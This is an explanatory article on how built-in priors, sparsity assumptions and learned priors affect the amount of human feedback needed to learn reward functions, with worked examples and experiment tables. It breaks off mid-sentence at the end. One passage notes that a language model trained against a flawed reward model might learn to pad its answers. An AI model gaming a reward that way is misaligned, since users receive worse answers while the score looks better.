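# Do built-in assumptions about human preferences reduce the feedback needed to learn them?

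## How preferences are learned from feedback, and what a prior does

In preference learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants from their actions, choices or answers. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down themselves. For example, nobody has a formula for a polite merge onto a motorway or for a helpful answer, but plenty of people can drive the merge, and most can pick the better of two answers. This evidence is called feedback, and it takes people time to give.

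A developer who wants to ask people for less feedback can build in assumptions about their preferences, such as that they care about only a few of the things a system could measure, or that a new user will want roughly what earlier users wanted. A correct assumption starts the system closer to the person's actual preferences, but a wrong one takes extra feedback to undo, and sometimes no amount is enough. Both effects follow from basic probability theory.

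### From feedback to a reward function

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or behaviour a number for how much the person wants it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, define it over trajectories, a trajectory being the whole course of what a robot does from start to finish. Many researchers also assume that the number is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as speed or distance from the nearest wall:

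r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Here x is a trajectory, each φ is a feature and each w is a weight. Learning what the person wants then means learning the weights.

In a demonstration, the person performs the task. In a comparison, the person picks one of two behaviours, and each comparison counts as one label. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model against a reward learned from people's comparisons.

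Jeon and colleagues treat both comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. In a demonstration, the set is implicit and far larger, because it includes every trajectory the person could have performed instead. In their example, a robot crosses a small grid with a rug on it, and the unknown reward has weights for keeping off the rug, not dirtying it and reaching the goal. Suppose the person compares a path over the rug with a path around it, and both end at the goal. The answer gives information about the rug but not about the goal weight, since both paths score the same on reaching the goal. If the person instead demonstrates the path around the rug, they have also chosen it over all the paths that stop short of the goal, so the demonstration rules out more possible weights. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse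 Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out that the answer to one comparison carries at most 1 bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the link between reward and choice has to be a probability. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones:

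P(the person chooses c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

The sum runs over all the options c′, and β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at large β the person almost always takes the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by modelling a person who settles for "good enough". Of all the patterns of choice that fall short of the best reward by a given amount on average, the Boltzmann formula gives the most random.

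With only two options it shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Zermelo introduced this model in 1929 and Bradley and Terry proposed it independently in 1952, according to *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026). With β = 1, a reward advantage of 0 gives a 50% chance of preferring A, an advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every reward changes nothing, so statisticians fix the values with an extra condition, commonly that they sum to zero. That condition is not enough if the items split into groups that are never compared with each other. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) therefore adds the requirement that a chain of comparisons connect every item to every other. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies the same point to RLHF: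 a reward model trained only on comparisons within one kind of text, such as poems against poems, has no sound basis for ranking a poem against anything else.

Bayes' rule turns the choice probabilities around:

P(r | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | r) × P(r)

The left side is the probability of each reward function given the feedback. P(feedback | r) comes from the choice model, which is the assumed link between what a person wants and what they choose. P(r) is the prior, the weight on each possible reward function before any feedback from the person or task in question. The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor that makes the total probability 1".

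Suppose the designers of a coffee-carrying robot consider only two reward functions. One favors a smooth trip over a fast one by a margin of 1, and the other favors the fast trip by the same margin. With β = 1, a person who wants smoothness picks the smooth trip with probability 0.73, and a person who wants speed picks it with probability 0.27. Seeing the person pick the smooth trip therefore multiplies the odds on smoothness by 2.7. Designers who began with 50% on smoothness are now at 73%, and designers who began with 80% are at 92%. Starting at odds of four to one had the same effect as about 1.4 such answers. If the designers had put 80% on speed instead, it would have taken the first one or two answers to bring the odds back to even.

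Real problems have too many possible reward functions to list. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) sample likely ones instead, which requires solving a planning problem for each sample. Others drop the prior and keep only the reward function that fits best. Jeon and colleagues describe this as the more recent practice with neural networks.

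### Where the assumptions sit

When preferences are learned with Bayes' rule, assumptions about people can enter through the family of reward functions considered, the prior over that family, and the choice model. It helps to distinguish these because published comparisons "with" and "without" prior knowledge often vary only one of them.

Much of the reduction in feedback comes from the choice of a family of reward functions, though this choice is seldom credited. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, run simulations on a ten-by-ten grid with five actions per cell. An unrestricted reward function on that grid has 500 unknown numbers, while a weighted sum of three features has three. Brown and Niekum point out that using a weighted sum loses no expressiveness, because a feature can be an arbitrarily complicated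 function, but this holds only until the features are chosen. If the chosen features omit something a person cares about, no reward function in the family matches that person's preferences, and feedback cannot add one. Bıyık and colleagues, like most of the work they build on, take the features as given.

A structured prior favours some reward functions because of an assumption about human preferences. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021), for example, describes a robot that learns which terrains a person wants it to drive on. If nothing is known about the person's preferences, all sets of reward weights start out equally likely. If some preference is known beforehand, a Dirichlet prior (a distribution over weights that sum to one) can favour the preferred terrains. According to Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) in *Bayesian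 Reinforcement Learning*, any such prior keeps a few odd data points from distorting the estimate, but it also slows convergence.

The word "prior" also has a looser use. Bıyık and colleagues have a person give demonstrations first, and call the resulting distribution over weights a prior for the questions that follow. This prior reduces the number of questions, but it is learned from the same person's demonstrations, which also count as feedback.

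The choice model affects how much feedback can reveal about preferences. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of feedback could reveal if there were an infinite amount of it. They found that comparisons with Boltzmann noise are more informative than comparisons without any. Someone who never errs picks A over B every time, whether A is slightly or vastly better, so the answers give only an order. If someone instead picks A 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry curve with β = 1 implies a reward gap of 1. This extra information depends on the curve, and if people's mistakes follow some other pattern, the system will compute precise gaps that are artefacts of the formula. Some assumption about errors is unavoidable, because behaviour alone provably cannot separate what people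 value from how they err. The Boltzmann formula remains the standard choice, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and presses of an emergency stop.

### What a flat prior assumes

An uninformative prior is meant to favour no reward function within its family. Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious candidate, a uniform prior, is less neutral than it looks. Their example amounts to a robot in a world with two rooms. In the first room, it can stay or move to the second. In the second, it can take either of two actions, but it cannot go back. Each of the four actions has a reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the person cares almost entirely about the long run.

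There are four possible policies, a policy being a rule for what to do in each situation. An even-handed prior would presumably give each a probability of 1/4 of being what the person wants. But the policy "stay in the first room, and in the second do the first thing" is best only if staying has a higher reward than the first thing, and the first thing has a higher reward than the second. Three independent draws can fall in six equally likely orders, so the probability of this is 1/6. By the same reasoning, the other policy that stays also has a probability of 1/6, and the two that leave have 1/3 each. A designer who meant to assume nothing has therefore assumed that the person is twice as likely to want the robot to leave the first room as to stay in it, because the second room offers two chances of a high reward.

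Lazzati and Metelli construct a different prior that is flat over policies. It has to be rebuilt for each environment and each choice model, and they show that a prior built for one environment may not be flat in another. So a designer can be neutral about weights or about behaviour in a particular environment, but generally not about both.

Statisticians have long known a version of this. In *Being an informed Bayesian*, Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014) say that a truly non-informative prior is impossible, because the effect of a constant prior depends on the scale on which it is defined. They simulated 20 data points from an exponential distribution, the standard model for waiting times, which can be described by a rate or by an average wait. The same prior improved the estimate of the rate as much as about 13 extra data points would, but worsened the estimate of the average as much as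 losing about 5 would.

The choice of features brings in assumptions in the same way. If a designer lists three features that all track speed and one that tracks safety, then independent priors of equal width on the four weights allow for much stronger preferences about speed than about safety, even though nobody decided that they should. Even the terrain study's uninformative prior gives zero probability to all the weights being equal, because any demonstration would then look rational.

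Flat priors are still useful as a baseline, and a claim that a structured prior "saved 80 labels" is only as meaningful as the baseline it was measured against.

### Reward functions that feedback cannot tell apart

More feedback does not always help, because different reward functions can fit the same feedback equally well. A reward function of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration by a person who is assumed to act optimally. Doubling all rewards does not change the best policy. Suppose a reward function also includes a bonus for entering the kitchen, and penalties for staying there and for leaving that exactly cancel the bonus after discounting. The ranking of plans stays the same. Skalse and colleagues proved that no number of demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational person can reveal whether such a term is present.

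It is often harmless for several reward functions to fit the same feedback. If the system only needs the best policy in the environment where it learned, almost any of them will do. Noise-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal the order of preferences but not their strength, which the system needs to weigh a gamble against a sure thing. The ambiguity can also cause problems when the system moves to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues show that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, and actions lead to different places in the new environment, the old data may put essentially no constraint on the learned reward wherever the two environments differ.

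When several reward functions fit the feedback equally well, something other than feedback has to decide between them. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they make this choice. Some methods pick any reward function that fits. Others plan for the worst one that fits, which tends to produce overcautious behaviour. A third group averages over all that fit, using a prior to weight them. No number of labels can distinguish between these reward functions, so more labels can't replace the prior or show that it is wrong about them.

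### Choosing the next question

A system that asks for comparisons can also reduce the number of labels it needs by choosing better comparisons. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a self-driving car has only the information that its owner likes to merge at a speed between 20 and 30 mph. Splitting that range in half would mean asking "24.9 or 25.1?", which people can't answer because the speeds are too close.

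The flaw lies in looking only for questions whose answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that under one popular method of this type, known as volume removal, showing the person the same trajectory twice counts as an ideal question. They replace it with expected information:

information = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(answer) is how unpredictable the person's answer is given all the information the system has so far. The subtracted term is how unpredictable the answer would still be if the weights were known, which is how much the person would be guessing. Two identical trajectories score 1 − 1 = 0, because the person's choice between them is a coin flip even when the weights are known.

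In the coffee robot example, with both reward functions at 50%, a question yields 0.16 bits when the preferred trip wins by a margin of 1, because the person will often choose the other trip. With a margin of 3, it yields 0.72 bits. Easy questions therefore yield more information, and the formula selects them without a separate rule about sparing users hard questions. If each question also carries a penalty, the robot can stop asking when even the best question is worth less than its penalty.

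Bıyık and colleagues prove that, with Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, collecting the demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order, because a system that already has a rough idea of the person's preferences can ask more informative questions. An accurate prior may therefore reduce the number of labels needed both by supplying information directly and by improving the choice of questions. An experiment that compares an informative prior and well-chosen questions with a flat prior and random questions cannot show whether the prior or the questions caused the reduction.

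### Counting the saving, with one weight

A method is more sample-efficient if it needs less feedback to reach a given level of performance. Researchers report this either by counting the labels each method needs to reach the same performance or by comparing how well the methods perform with the same number of labels.

Medical statisticians, whose observations are expensive, have a well-developed version of the label count called effective sample size. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* describes it, in simple cases, as the number of observations the prior is worth. The usual method, set out in *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size*, is to find how many observations a vague prior would need to match the prior plus n observations, then subtract n. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed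 Prior Impact*, warn that how much information a prior contains is a separate question from its effect on inferences from the data at hand. A confident prior contains a lot of information even when it is wrong.

A single weight is enough to see all of this. Suppose each answer equals the true weight w plus random noise with variance 1, a set-up that Reimherr and colleagues also use. The prior is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with centre c and variance 1/m. After n answers with average ȳ, the best estimate is

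estimate = (m·c + n·ȳ) / (m + n)

The prior acts exactly like m earlier answers that averaged c, and with m = 20 it is nominally worth 20 observations. Write δ for the distance between c and the true weight. Noise in the answers contributes n/(m + n)² to the mean squared error, and the misplaced centre contributes the square of mδ/(m + n). Together:

mean squared error = (n + m²δ²) / (m + n)²

A flat prior corresponds to m = 0, which leaves 1/n.

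| Observations | Flat prior | Prior centred exactly | Centre off by 0.5 | Centre off by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.122 | 0.456 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0069 | 0.0139 | 0.0347 |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00096 | 0.00106 | 0.00135 |

After 10 observations, the exactly centred prior has an error of 0.011, which the flat prior reaches only after 90. That saves 80 observations with a prior nominally worth 20, because a centre that hits the truth exactly contains more information than 20 observations could have supplied. Reimherr and colleagues call such priors super-informative. Their own measure counts the remaining uncertainty as well as the error, and by that measure the same prior would be worth 35 observations. Real prior knowledge is slightly off. If the centre misses by the typical amount that a variance of 1/20 implies, the error after 10 observations is 1/30, which the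 flat prior reaches after 30, so the saving is the expected 20. Tests on simulated people that centre the prior on the simulated truth will show the larger saving.

As data accumulate, the prior's benefit looks very different depending on whether it is reported as labels saved or as the gap in error. At 1,000 observations, the exactly centred prior still saves about 40 labels, and by the formula its saving never drops below that. The gap in error, however, has shrunk from 0.089 to 0.00004, which is too small to matter in practice.

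With the centre off by 0.5, the error after 10 observations is 0.122, slightly worse than with no prior. With the centre off by 1, it is 0.456, about what two observations would give without a prior. Comparing the formula with 1/n shows that the prior helps as long as δ² is below 1/n + 2/m. For a centre off by 0.5, that covers the first six observations, and for a centre off by 1, only the first. When m = 20, a prior whose centre is off by less than about 0.32 never does worse on average than a flat one.

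The damage from a misplaced centre fades as observations accumulate, because its share of the error shrinks roughly as 1/n², while the share due to noise shrinks as 1/n. Noise eventually dominates, and the columns of the table converge. A prior whose centre is off by 1 gives 4.6 times the flat prior's error at 10 observations, 3.5 times at 100 and 1.35 times at 1,000. This recovery requires that every answer carry information about the weight in question and that the noise match what the formula assumes. Demonstrations cannot reveal the kitchen bonus, so no number of them would correct a wrong prior about it.

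## Assuming that only a few features matter

A prior on a single weight helps only if it is centred near the true value. When there are thousands of weights, a designer can instead assume only that most of them are zero and use feedback to find out which. Statisticians call this assumption sparsity. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) worked out how much this assumption can reduce the feedback needed when that feedback consists of comparisons. In one of their examples, a person choosing a smartphone considers the price, camera and interface but barely cares where the phone was made.

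### The two error rates

In their setting, the reward is again a weighted sum, here of d fixed features, and at most k of the weights differ from zero. A person answers n comparisons, with mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry curve or a similar one. Yao and colleagues score the estimated weights by how well they reproduce the reward gaps in the pairs the person saw:

error = average over the n pairs of (estimated gap − true gap)²

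The minimax rate describes how this error falls with n for the best possible method, on whichever reward function is hardest for it. Earlier researchers had found a rate of d/n when any weights are possible. Under sparsity, Yao and colleagues prove, it becomes

k·log(d/k) / n

where log is the natural logarithm. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model that they use in their experiments, represents each answer by 2,048 numbers. If 100 of those mattered, k·log(d/k) would be about 300, against 2,048 without the assumption. The rates therefore suggest that the same error needs roughly seven times fewer comparisons.

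That figure ignores constants, which are large. In the paper's upper bound for the sparse case, the constant multiplying the rate is about 1,300 for the Bradley-Terry model if rewards never differ by more than 1. The error cannot exceed 4 with rewards on that scale, so the bound is uninformative until n approaches 100,000. The rates are a guide to how the number of labels needed grows with d and k, but the saving at a few hundred or a few thousand labels has to be measured in experiments.

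### Where the logarithm comes from

If the designer knew which k features mattered, the system could ignore the rest and the error would fall as k/n. The logarithm appears because the system also has to find out which features matter.

In the simplest case, one feature decides every answer. A feature unrelated to the person's preferences still agrees with each answer half the time by chance, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with the first ten. Among 2,048 such features, about two will agree with all ten and can't yet be told apart from the one that matters. Each further comparison halves the number of these false matches, so doubling the number of candidate features requires only one more comparison.

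When k of the d features matter, the candidates are sets of k features, and there are about 10¹⁷² ways to choose 100 features from 2,048. Yao and colleagues' proof works like the example. For any one set, the chance that noise pushes the error above a given level shrinks exponentially as n grows. The chance that this happens for at least one set is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound). That sum has at most (e·d/k)ᵏ terms, where e is about 2.718, so the allowed error has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of that number, k·log(d/k) + k, to offset them. Dividing by n gives the rate. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls*, interpret the same rate in ordinary regression as the logarithm of the number of candidate models divided by the number of observations.

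Identifying one set out of 10¹⁷² takes about 570 bits, and a comparison supplies at most one, so even a cleverer method would need at least about 570 comparisons. Yao and colleagues use a similar count to prove the formal lower bound. They construct a large collection of sparse reward functions that differ enough to matter, and show that n answers carry too little information to tell them apart.

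### A penalty that does not need k

The method that attains the sparse rate is impossible to run at this size. It fits a reward function to every set of k features and keeps the best, and it needs to be given k. The practical substitute, l1 regularisation (the "lasso" in ordinary regression), puts a charge on weights:

minimise: misfit + λ·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Misfit measures how improbable the person's answers are under the choice model, averaged over the n comparisons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

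Moving a weight away from zero adds λ to the penalty for every unit moved, so the weight stays at exactly zero unless the move reduces the misfit by more than λ per unit. For a feature that doesn't matter, any apparent improvement is noise averaged over n answers, so its typical size is proportional to 1/√n. The largest of 2,048 such noise terms is about four times the typical one, and setting λ slightly above that largest term keeps the irrelevant features out. Choosing λ requires knowing n, d and the noise level, but not k, because the fit determines how many features keep nonzero weights.

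The penalised method is more convenient but needs more data, because its error falls as k·log(d)/n. With 100 relevant features out of 2,048, k·log(d) is about 760, so the predicted saving drops from a factor of seven to a factor of 2.7. Yao and colleagues note that in ordinary regression other efficient methods can reach the lower rate.

In Bayesian terms, the penalised estimate is the most probable reward function under a prior that peaks sharply at zero for every weight (a Laplace distribution). Since λ shrinks as 1/√n while the total evidence grows as n, the implied prior becomes sharper with more labels, and is twice as sharp at 3,200 labels as at 800. A designer's beliefs about people would have no reason to change with dataset size, so the penalty is better understood as a filter against noise.

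### What the comparisons have to contain

The k·log(d)/n rate also requires a condition on the pairs shown to the person. Without it, Yao and colleagues guarantee only the slower rate √(k·log(d)/n), at which halving the error takes four times as many labels instead of twice as many.

The condition applies to errors in the weights that fall mostly on a few features. Any such error must change the reward gaps between paired options, and the average squared change must be at least half the squared size of the error. Statisticians call this a restricted eigenvalue condition. It fails if the paired options never differ on some feature that matters, as with the robot's two paths that both reached the goal. It also fails if two features always rise and fall together, because the system can raise one weight and lower the other without changing any prediction.

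Raskutti and colleagues consider an extreme case of the second problem, in which all d features are identical. The prediction error is then only about 1/n, but no amount of data reveals the individual weights. Similarly, a reward model that is accurate on familiar pairs may not be accurate on unfamiliar ones. If the longer answers in the training pairs were always more detailed too, the model could learn to reward length when people actually preferred detail. A language model trained against it might then learn to pad its answers.

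The penalty can also lead to the wrong features being chosen when a full search would find the right ones. Another example from Raskutti and colleagues has three features and two noise-free measurements. The features have values (1, −2, −1) in the first measurement and (2, −3, −3) in the second. Only the first feature matters, with a weight of 1, so the outcomes are 1 and 2. Weights of (0, −⅓, −⅓) produce the same outcomes, and the penalty is smaller for them because their total size is ⅔ instead of 1. A search over single features would have found the correct weights.

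Identifying exactly which features matter is harder than predicting choices. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rankings of several items, such as the finishing order in a horse race, where each item also has a baseline value. If k features matter, the weights can be identified only when any 2k features vary independently of one another after allowing for the baselines. This is because two candidate reward functions with k features each can differ in up to 2k weights. To guarantee recovering exactly the right set of features, Liu and colleagues also require that no relevant weight be too small.

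With text, the way developers generate the answers to be compared affects how those answers differ. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets whose annotators had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with "diverse values", and the results differ more in content. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying for any labels.

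### Tests on simulated and real preferences

In their simulations, Yao and colleagues used 100 features with independent random values, which makes the eigenvalue condition easier to satisfy. They picked k of these features at random, gave them random weights and generated answers from the Bradley-Terry model. Over 20 repetitions, the penalised method had a lower error than the same fit without a penalty. Its advantage was larger with fewer relevant features and with fewer comparisons. These results confirm the theory for simulated preferences that were sparse by design.

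The tests on language models used real preferences from two datasets. In rm-static, people chose between machine-written replies to users' requests. SHP contains human-written replies from Reddit. Yao and colleagues replaced the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single reward, and applied the penalty to that layer's weights.

They first trained only the last layer and froze the rest of the network, known as the backbone. This matches the theory, since the 2,048 features stay fixed. Learning the features required no preference labels, because they came from the model's pretraining on text. With λ set to 0.5/√n without tuning, the penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3 points, and it helped on both datasets at every number of labels tried.

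Yao and colleagues report accuracy at equal numbers of labels rather than the number of labels saved, so the predicted factor of seven remains untested. It is also unclear whether sparsity caused the gain. With 800 labels, the model has more weights than labels, so an unpenalised fit could match even random labels, and almost any constraint on the weights should help. The obvious alternative is a penalty that shrinks all the weights without setting any to zero. Yao and colleagues used a routine amount of this shrinkage in training, but they report no test of tuning it as an alternative to sparsity.

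When they trained the whole network, the gains were smaller:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with best penalty | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rm-static | Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 1.3 |
| rm-static | Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 0.9 |
| rm-static | Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 1.0 |
| SHP | Pythia-70M | 60.8% | 62.1% | 1.3 |
| SHP | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.4% | 65.5% | 1.1 |
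| SHP | Llama-3.2-3B | 66.5% | 67.3% | 0.8 |

Even these numbers are probably slightly too high, because each "best penalty" is the best of 13 strengths, with accuracies averaged over three or five runs. If luck typically moved each average by 0.3 points, the luckiest of 13 would be about 0.5 points above the typical one. Yao and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve through all the runs on rm-static, which reduces this effect, and found a gain of 0.9 points for each of the two smaller models.

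The drop from 3 points to about 0.9 has several plausible explanations, which the experiments don't separate. The theory assumes fixed features, and full training changes them. The network can double a feature and halve its weight, which lowers the penalty and leaves the reward unchanged. With or without a penalty, it can also learn to concentrate whatever predicts preferences in a few features, so that the last layer's 2,048 weights are no longer equally likely to matter. The penalty also doesn't restrain the weights outside the last layer, which are nearly all of the network's weights. The amount of data may matter as well, because an assumption helps less when there are more labels. Full training made one pass through a dataset, and rm-static has 76,300 comparisons, whereas the tests with frozen features included runs with 800 and 3,200.

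### Zeros in the model and zeros in the person

With the backbone frozen, about 4.5% of the weights in the penalised model for rm-static were nonzero at 800 labels, or roughly 92 of 2,048. The penalty produces zeros whether or not people's preferences are sparse, and the share was 7.5% at 3,200 labels with a weaker penalty, so the count doesn't show that people judge answers by about 92 things. The SHP figures are almost the same, at 4.2% and 7.2%, although the replies and the people judging them were quite different. The similarity seems to come more from the penalty, which was the same for both datasets, than from the preferences of either group.

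In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) simulated data with 100 predictors and 200 observations. When all 100 predictors mattered, the lasso greatly overstated how sparse the model was. Each weight was small, so the lasso set many of them to zero, even though those predictors together had real predictive power. They point out that a method that assumes sparsity cannot be used to measure how sparse a model is.

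They therefore left the share of nonzero weights open and estimated it from the data. In five of six economic datasets, the estimates favoured including more than a handful of predictors. Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, re-examined an earlier version of the analysis and found that the result depended on the distribution assumed for the weights, so even an estimate from a method designed to measure sparsity may partly reflect its prior.

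Whether a reward is sparse also depends on the choice of features. A reward that depends on one blend of all 2,048 numbers is sparse only if the blend itself counts as a feature, which is one reason to look for a few shared components instead. There is no particular reason to expect the coordinates of a network's last layer to match the things people care about. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from the most prominent features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as features that are easier to interpret. On a test of truthfulness, one of its top ten features responds to untrue remarks.

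### When many features matter a little

Suppose a person cares strongly about a few features and slightly about hundreds more. Raskutti and colleagues cover this case by limiting the sum of |w|^q, for some q between 0 and 1, instead of the number of nonzero weights. For ordinary regression, the error then falls as

(log(d)/n)^(1 − q/2)

times a constant that depends on the limit. At q = 0, this is the sparse case again, and halving the error takes twice as many observations. At q = 1, where many small weights are allowed, it takes four times as many.

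The reason is that only weights larger than about √(log(d)/n) can be distinguished from noise. The best approach is to estimate those and ignore the rest, although each ignored weight adds a small error. As data accumulate, the threshold falls and more weights exceed it. The rise from 4.5% to 7.5% is what we would expect if human preferences were like this, but two data points are weak evidence.

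The assumption no longer reduces the feedback needed if enough features matter. For the penalised method, again ignoring constants, k·log(d) exceeds d once about 270 of the 2,048 features are relevant.

Movva and colleagues provide some evidence of how well a short list of features can predict real judgements of text. They trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between the text embeddings (numerical summaries) of paired answers, without using the preference labels. This produced 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active in a typical pair. Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement available from the embeddings. These figures imply that the embeddings achieved about 80% of the full reward model's improvement, so less than half of the features' shortfall came from reducing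 the embeddings to a short list.

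## Inverse reinforcement learning with priors written by hand or learned from other tasks

A sparsity assumption limits how many features can matter, but it doesn't specify which ones matter or whether people like or dislike them. A robot's designer often has more specific knowledge, such as that most places in a house are neither good nor bad for a given errand, or that people nearly always want a robot to avoid obstacles. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, where the feedback is demonstrations, first wrote such knowledge by hand and later trained systems to learn it from earlier tasks.

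### A probability for every reward function

Early inverse reinforcement learning algorithms returned a single reward function, even though several usually fit the same demonstrations. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead used Bayes' rule to give every reward function a probability.

Ramachandran and Amir apply Boltzmann rationality to each step separately. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward, under a reward function R, that an expert can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. The earlier formula, with Q(s, a) in place of r(c), gives the probability that the expert takes action a. They assume that the expert is pursuing reward, not exploring, and follows the same policy throughout, so each step counts as separate evidence. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps by the prior P(R) gives, up to a constant,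 the posterior probability of R given the demonstrations.

The PolicyWalk algorithm samples likely reward functions by taking a random walk over a grid of them. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward function. It always moves there if the neighbour is more probable than the current one, and moves there half the time if the neighbour is half as probable. In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute the posterior's normalising constant.

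PolicyWalk avoids most of the planning for each sample by keeping the best policy for the current reward function and replanning only when some other action becomes better. At the end, the system averages the reward functions it has visited and plans for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the resulting policy has the smallest expected loss. They also prove that with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof doesn't cover other priors, so a designer who adds knowledge to the prior loses that guarantee.

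### Priors written by hand

Ramachandran and Amir match the prior to the kind of problem:

| Belief about the task | Prior |
|---|---|
| Nothing is known | Uniform between a lowest and a highest reward |
| Most states hardly matter | Gaussian or Laplace, centred on zero |
| A few states are goals and the rest have little reward | Beta, with peaks at both ends of the range |
| Neighbouring states have similar rewards | Ising, which links the rewards of neighbours |

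A prior written by hand can easily fail to match the belief behind it. The Beta prior is meant for tasks with a few goals, but the paper's version is symmetric, so it puts half of all states in the upper half of the reward range. An asymmetric version would have fitted the description better.

An algorithm can also have an implicit prior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, provided the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known. The Laplace prior has a sharp peak at zero and is the same prior that underlies l1 regularisation.

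Their first experiment compared the new method, with a uniform prior, against Ng and Russell's algorithm on randomly generated problems. The new method had much lower errors, but the two differ in more than their priors. The test of an informed prior came in a set of adventure games. A state in these games is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked, and neighbouring states differ in one fact. Once the player has the treasure, the lock no longer matters, so neighbours often have similar rewards. The Ising prior expresses this as

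P(R) ∝ exp(−J·Σ R(s)R(s′) − H·Σ R(s))

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. If J is negative, reward functions that give neighbours the same sign are more probable. Evidence that one state is good then also counts in favour of its neighbours, including those the expert never visited. H shifts the overall level.

The Ising prior led to clearly lower errors than the uniform and Gaussian priors. But Ramachandran and Amir plotted those errors against the number of states in the game and did not vary the number of demonstrations. The experiment is therefore evidence that an informed prior makes learning from the same behaviour more accurate, but it does not show how much feedback the prior saved. They also generated the games themselves and chose a prior that suited the games.

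### MandRIL: learning where to start

Nobody can write by hand a sensible prior over the reward of every possible camera image. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) presents MandRIL, a method designed to learn such a prior from earlier tasks. MandRIL is a form of meta-learning, in which a system practises on many tasks so that it can pick up new ones quickly.

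MandRIL's reward function is a neural network that takes images as input. The choice model is again Boltzmann rationality, this time over whole trajectories. With this model, MandRIL improves the network by comparing how often the demonstrator visited each state with how often a planner using the current reward function would visit it. It raises the reward for states the demonstrator visited more often and lowers it for states the planner would visit more often.

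Training uses one loop inside another. For each earlier task, such as fetching a cup, the system splits the demonstrations into two sets.

1. In the inner loop, the system starts from shared weights θ and takes one or a few steps that make the first set of demonstrations more probable. With a single step, the adapted weights are φ = θ − α·∇L₁(θ), where L₁ measures how improbable the first set is and α is the step size.
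2. The system then computes L₂(φ), which measures how improbable the second set is under the adapted weights.
3. In the outer loop, it adjusts θ to reduce L₂(φ), summed over a batch of tasks.

The outer loop therefore scores θ only by how well the network performs after adapting. To adjust θ, the system has to calculate how a change in θ would have altered the inner step, including the planner's behaviour. This takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues also assume that the system already has an accurate model of how actions change the environment.

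For a new task, the system starts from θ and adjusts it in a few steps using the new user's demonstrations. Before those steps, θ is a poor guess at what anyone wants. In one set of simulated houses, the network succeeded on 20.7% of new tasks before adapting and 77.3% after adapting to five demonstrations.

### Why a few steps act like a Gaussian prior

The single-weight example from earlier makes the connection to priors concrete. There, the best estimate was (m·c + n·ȳ)/(m + n), a weighted average of the prior's centre c and the average answer ȳ. Now suppose there is no explicit prior. The system starts at θ and moves to reduce half the squared distance between its estimate and ȳ. With a step size of 0.5, each step closes half the remaining gap, so after k steps

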